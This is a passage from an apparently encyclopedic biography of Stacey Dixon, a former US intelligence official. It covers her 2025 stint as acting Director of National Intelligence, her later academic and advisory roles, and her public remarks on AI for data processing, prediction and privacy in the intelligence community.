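Haines left office when Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2025. The Senate had not yet scheduled a hearing for Gabbard, his nominee, so Dixon became acting director. Politico first reported the news the day before the inauguration, and an ODNI spokesperson confirmed it to Reuters, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Chooses Stacy Dixon to Serve as Acting Director of National Intelligence* (2025). Defense One (2025) listed her among the officials who would lead national security departments until Trump's nominees arrived.

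The word "chooses" in that headline may be too strong, because standing in for the director is part of the PDDNI's job. Dixon was the obvious person to take over unless Trump picked someone else, so the arrangement is not good evidence that he particularly wanted her.

Little is publicly known about what she did in the post. On 23 January Trump gave the director and the attorney general 15 days to draw up a plan for releasing the remaining files on President Kennedy's assassination, but Dixon left the post before the deadline.

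Trump replaced her on 25 January with Lora Shiao, ODNI's chief operating officer. The New York Times reported a reason that day, citing an unnamed senior Trump official. According to The Post Millennial, a conservative news site that relayed the report, the official said Trump wanted someone "who aligns with his priorities." Presidents often replace their predecessors' appointees for this reason, and the quoted remark contains no accusation against her.

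Coverage of her removal also linked her to Biden's diversity programmes. She had told the Senate in 2021 that she would oversee diversity work across the community, as Biden's executive orders required, but the official's quoted explanation did not mention that work. The Post Millennial also repeated a rumour, from a social media post citing one unnamed official, that she was working against Gabbard's nomination. The post offered no evidence, so there is no good reason to believe the rumour.

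GAO's *Director of National Intelligence*, the official record of the vacancy, lists Dixon and then Shiao as acting directors. Shiao served until Gabbard took office in February. Dixon had no Senate-confirmed successor as principal deputy director until July, when Gabbard welcomed Aaron Lukas to the post (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Welcomes Aaron Lukas as Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence*, 2025). In 2025 Dixon received distinguished service medals from both ODNI and the Defense Department.

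### Work since 2025

Dixon returned to Georgia Tech, this time to teach national intelligence. She is a Distinguished Professor of the Practice, a title for people who teach from professional experience, in the Sam Nunn School of International Affairs. She still held the post in September 2026, according to *Dixon, Deptula Join Riverside Research Board of Trustees* (Smith, 2026).

She joined that board in the same month, along with David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general. Riverside Research is a nonprofit that does research for the government, much of it on defence and intelligence. Her CV also lists a current seat on the Georgia Tech Advisory Board. She has left the Coast Guard Academy's Board of Visitors, to which the president had appointed her.

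Dixon has also taken two roles in business. WestExec Advisors, a Washington consulting firm that former officials founded in 2017, listed her as a principal in its profile *Stacey Dixon*, which was online in May 2026. Haines worked with the firm before becoming director. Paladin Capital Group, which invests in cybersecurity, AI and other advanced technology, listed Dixon as a strategic advisor in its profile *The Honorable Stacey Dixon, PhD* in August 2026. She probably still holds both positions, since neither firm has announced her departure. Both profiles mention "several boards" without naming them, so the list above may be incomplete.

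At Paladin, she belongs to a group that advises on the firm's investments and helps the companies it owns shares in, according to Paladin Capital Group's announcement of her appointment. In 2021, she told senators that the government took too long to award contracts, and some of Paladin's companies are likely to be the kind of small company she had in mind. She now has a professional interest in faster contracts, which is relevant when she speaks about how agencies should buy technology.

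## Public statements on artificial intelligence

Dixon's known public remarks on AI date from August 2018 to May 2024. She mostly used "AI" to mean machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. She usually presented AI as a way to cope with more data than analysts could read.

### At IARPA, 2018–2019

Dixon made her first remarks as IARPA's incoming director in an interview released on 14 August 2018 on the podcast *Intelligence Matters*. C4ISRNET (2018) reported that she called machine learning "extremely important" to the intelligence community's research. She said agencies would need algorithms that they could trust, understand and leave running without worry.

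Her main example was software that forecasts cyberattacks. It uses "sensors", which can be physical devices or methods of analysis, to predict which industry or organisation is vulnerable. One related system used security experts' social media posts and hackers' conversations on the dark web, and C4ISRNET reported its accuracy as 84 per cent.

Dixon warned that a tool with too many false alarms is not much use, because people stop believing it. The arithmetic supports her. Suppose hackers will attack 10 of 1,000 companies this week, and the software flags nine of them but also 5 per cent of the other 990. With about 50 false alarms and nine real warnings, roughly 85 per cent of the warnings are wrong. The software still classifies about 95 per cent of the companies correctly, but software that never predicted an attack would classify 99 per cent correctly. A figure like 84 per cent therefore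 means little without the rate of false alarms.

She also wanted an audit trail, a record of how a model reached its prediction, so that analysts would trust it more. An analyst who can see that a warning rests on one old forum post can discount it. An audit trail is fairly easy to provide when a model adds up a few signals, but much harder for a large neural network, whose output depends on millions of numbers that have no obvious meaning on their own.

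In the same interview she called China's billion-dollar projects in AI and synthetic biology "scary", because spending on that scale can change what research gets done. She said the United States was already losing some researchers who would otherwise have stayed. CBS News' *New head of "DARPA for spies"* (2018) described this more cautiously, as a possible effect of the Chinese investment. C4ISRNET quoted no figures from her, so the size of the loss she had in mind is unclear.

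On 18 September 2018 Dixon joined a Defense One panel called "The Human Machine Team". The National Archives' *IARPA Director, Leading Program Scientists Tout “Human Machine Team”* (2018) records that all four panellists wanted AI to support human analysts, but it does not quote her. It fairly criticises the panellists for giving examples mostly of what machines could do, such as recognising faces, and barely discussing how the agencies themselves would have to change. A working analyst in the audience asked whether the intelligence community was ready for recruits who had grown up with constantly improving technology.

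Dixon also gave a 31-minute podcast interview in February 2019. GovCIO Media's *Dr. Stacey Dixon, Director, IARPA* describes it only as covering the positives and negatives of new technology.

In a written interview from early 2019, The Cipher Brief's *Seeking the Security Flaws in Booming Technologies*, Dixon explained why IARPA was starting two programmes on AI security, SAILS and TrojAI. She did not see others in the intelligence community investing in the problem, and she expected the whole world to depend on these algorithms. IARPA faced the problem itself because it was building on an algorithm whose data set it did not own.

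She was also sceptical of companies that sell prediction software by claiming it would have foreseen past events such as the Arab Spring. Such claims are weak because the seller already knows what happened. If a company tracks 1,000 indicators, and each has a 1 per cent chance of jumping at random in any given month, about 10 will jump in the month before a revolution. The company can then present those 10 as warning signs. Dixon wanted better tests and common data sets so that buyers could compare products fairly. IARPA already tested MATERIAL's translation and search systems in this way.

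Her reply to critics of military AI was less convincing. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone video with machine learning. Dixon said that working voluntarily with the government "is not evil" and does not make anyone a bad person, but she did not address the protesters' specific objection to helping with warfare. She turned instead to companies that hide cyberattacks to protect their reputations. Some had refused to give IARPA data about attacks on them, even with a third party holding it, and she said such refusals could stop a programme or end it early.

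### At NGA, 2019–2021

NGA already held an enormous amount of data when Dixon returned as deputy director. In an interview with The Cipher Brief from late 2019 or early 2020, she said that over the next five years the agency would make more use of what it called "triple A" (automation, augmentation and artificial intelligence). She expected software to take over routine tasks first and more complex ones later, always in partnership with analysts. People would then have more time for problems that involve incomplete data and require creativity and instinct.

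NGA had not collected its older data with machine learning in mind. It could spend money converting that data, or make sure that new data arrived in a usable form and build its collection from those. Old data are valuable for prediction because models are trained on how past events unfolded. Dixon left the choice open, but said that preparing data takes "way more" resources than people think.

She returned to the subject in July 2021, in her written answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Asked how she would improve analysis, she said that analysts needed to reach data more easily and quickly, and that this depended on using AI to find, tag and process it. Asked how to improve collection, she made four recommendations, the first of which was to use AI to process large amounts of data. Such processing can make collection more useful, because a satellite picture has little value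 if nobody has time to examine it.

However, Dixon also told the committee that the community's most significant privacy challenge was ensuring that its protections "keep pace with technological advancements". The tagging she recommended elsewhere illustrates this challenge. A photograph or message about an American may go unnoticed in a huge, disorganised collection, but once software has tagged it with a name, place and date, anyone with access can find it in seconds. She proposed combining privacy-protecting technology with clear rules and effective oversight, but did not identify any existing rule that had fallen behind.

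### The Unity pilot

Dixon described the most specific AI project of her time as PDDNI on 26 April 2022, in a keynote at the GEOINT Symposium, the main annual conference on geospatial intelligence. Her first priority was "integrating the INTs", the disciplines of intelligence collection. Agencies usually divide these into five: human sources, intercepted signals, imagery and maps, technical measurements (such as traces of radiation), and publicly available information.

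According to Trajectory Magazine's *Integrating the INTs*, a pilot programme called Unity was to combine knowledge from different disciplines and connect agencies' existing software and working methods. Dixon said machine-learning models would improve Unity's output and help analysts sift "enormous quantities of noise".

In a hypothetical use of such a system, a ship suspected of smuggling switches off its tracking beacon, and an intercepted radio call places it in an area with 400 vessels. Without the system, an analyst would have to request satellite images, wait for them and check all 400. Linked software could send the radio fix straight to the satellite's operators, compare the new images with older pictures of the ship, and show the analyst the three closest matches. Intelligence officers call sending the fix to the satellite's operators "tipping and cueing", because a detection by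 one sensor is used to aim another. Dixon said that closer connections would greatly reduce the time between sensing something and acting on it.

The software could leave the right ship out of the three, and the analyst may then never look at it. This is the opposite of the false alarms that Dixon discussed in 2018, and it is harder to notice.

ODNI does not appear to have published any results from the Unity pilot, so there is no good basis for calling it a success or a failure. ODNI's own account of the speech, *ODNI, IC partners explore “GEOINT* (Moody, 2022), covers the "fusion of INTs" but does not mention the pilot.

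### The 2023 data strategy

In July 2023, ODNI published a 2023 to 2025 data strategy for all 18 organisations in the intelligence community. The strategy describes the "central challenge" as fielding data, analytics and AI at a competitive pace and scale, as quoted in GovCon Wire's *Inside the Intelligence Community’s Exploration of AI*. Dixon's role in writing the strategy is not public, but she promoted it in at least one speech.

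She had set out similar priorities on 3 August, at a discussion held by the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an association of contractors and officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Office of National Intelligence Adopting AI for Data Processing* (2023) reports that she was "excited" by AI but worried that its wide availability gave adversaries, including terrorists, better access to harmful technology. She said ODNI already used AI for some automation, though not widely enough, and would adopt more "incrementally". She said the first step was to prepare the data and hire people who understood both the data and the algorithms.

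Preparing data means, first of all, labelling it. Suppose NGA wants a model that can find missile launchers in satellite pictures. The usual method is to show it thousands of pictures in which someone has already marked the launchers. If an analyst needs one minute per picture, marking 100,000 takes about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks. This is the kind of effort Dixon said people underestimate.

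Another agency may already have labeled pictures of the same launchers, but that helps NGA only if it can find out the pictures exist. Lori Wade, the intelligence community's chief data officer, wanted each agency to catalogue its own data and then add the entries to a common catalogue, according to GovCon Wire's *Focus on AI & Data Non-Negotiable for IC of Tomorrow, Leaders Say*.

Even after finding the pictures, NGA can't use them if it lacks permission or can't read the format. Smaller mismatches, such as one agency recording local time and another Greenwich time, may also keep a model from connecting a radio signal with a photograph taken at the same moment. Agencies also have reasons to resist sharing, since a catalogue of everything they know would be very useful to a foreign spy.

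Large language models weaken part of this argument because they learn much from unlabelled text. Agencies still need labelled examples to check the models' answers. They also need accurate secrecy markings, or a model may repeat something from a top-secret report to someone not cleared to read it.

Dixon addressed the strategy directly on 21 September 2023, in a keynote at the Potomac Officers Club's Intel Summit. She promised a "seamless environment" for sharing data across the community, according to GovCon Wire's *Strategic Competition & Data Take Center Stage*. That environment would take time to build, which may be why she had been careful in August to say that AI would arrive in stages.

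### Privacy and purchased data

In the September speech, Dixon also gave her fullest public reply to the privacy objections. She acknowledged "a lot of suspicion of the Intelligence Community" and "a lot of concern" about the data that agencies buy from companies.

Some of that data comes from ordinary phone apps that record where their users go, and brokers collect and sell the records. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but government agencies have bought similar records from brokers without one. Critics regard this as a way around the Constitution.

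AI makes the objection stronger. One record of a phone outside a clinic reveals little. Software that combines millions of records can work out where the phone is each night, infer who probably owns it, and list every clinic, church and political meeting the owner visited. Removing names from the data therefore protects people much less than they might expect.

Dixon replied that the agencies had to keep building trust and make the public and Congress more comfortable with how they use such data. GovCon Wire quotes her as saying that ODNI was developing a framework on commercially available information and would publish it. According to Broadband Breakfast, she had said at the Intelligence and National Security Alliance discussion in August that ODNI was building civil liberties protections into its AI models, but the article does not describe those protections.

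ODNI kept the promise in 2024, when it announced a policy framework to govern how agencies obtain and process commercial data and accepted that such data raise "novel issues" for privacy and civil liberties (*Press Releases 2024*). Publishing the rules was an improvement, because outsiders could now read and criticise them. But it only partly answers the objection, because people who think the government should need a warrant for this information want a legal limit on buying it, and the framework still lets agencies buy it.

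### Generative AI and remarks since 2024

Dixon's last known public remarks on AI as PDDNI are in her keynote to the GEOINT Symposium on 6 May 2024, *PDDNI Dixon As-Delivered Remarks at GEOINT 2024 Symposium* (Dixon, 2024). She said that agencies can apply AI to their vast collections only when they can integrate the data. Taken literally, this is too strong, because software can find ships in satellite pictures without other kinds of intelligence. She probably meant that the largest gains come from combining sources.

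She also warned that people could already make convincing altered or simulated images, and that some intended to use them to undermine trust. Such fakes are a particular problem for governments that publish satellite pictures as evidence, as the United States and its partners did before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Generative AI makes these images easier to create, but Dixon did not use the term, and people were faking photographs long before the technology existed.

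Others at ODNI were more explicit. The Japan Times (2024) reported on Bengal, a project to make large language models safe for intelligence work, amid worries that a model might expose secrets or make things up. Tim McKinnon, the data scientist who managed the project, said the aim was to work with a model "with trust". Dixon was ODNI's second-in-command at the time, but she did not make this statement or manage the project.

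Dixon does not appear to have spoken publicly about generative AI by name, or about the risk that people could lose control of very advanced systems. This does not show what she thinks about either. She may have discussed them at events whose speeches are not public. *Kalaris Intelligence Conference 2023* (Georgetown University, 2023) lists her as a keynote speaker at the university's technology policy conference that November. Georgia Tech has also listed her, as a former PDDNI, to open an intelligence event whose first panel included the deputy director of the CIA's AI office. Her published statement on joining Paladin Capital Group, which invests in AI companies, mentions "emerging and disruptive trends" but not AI.
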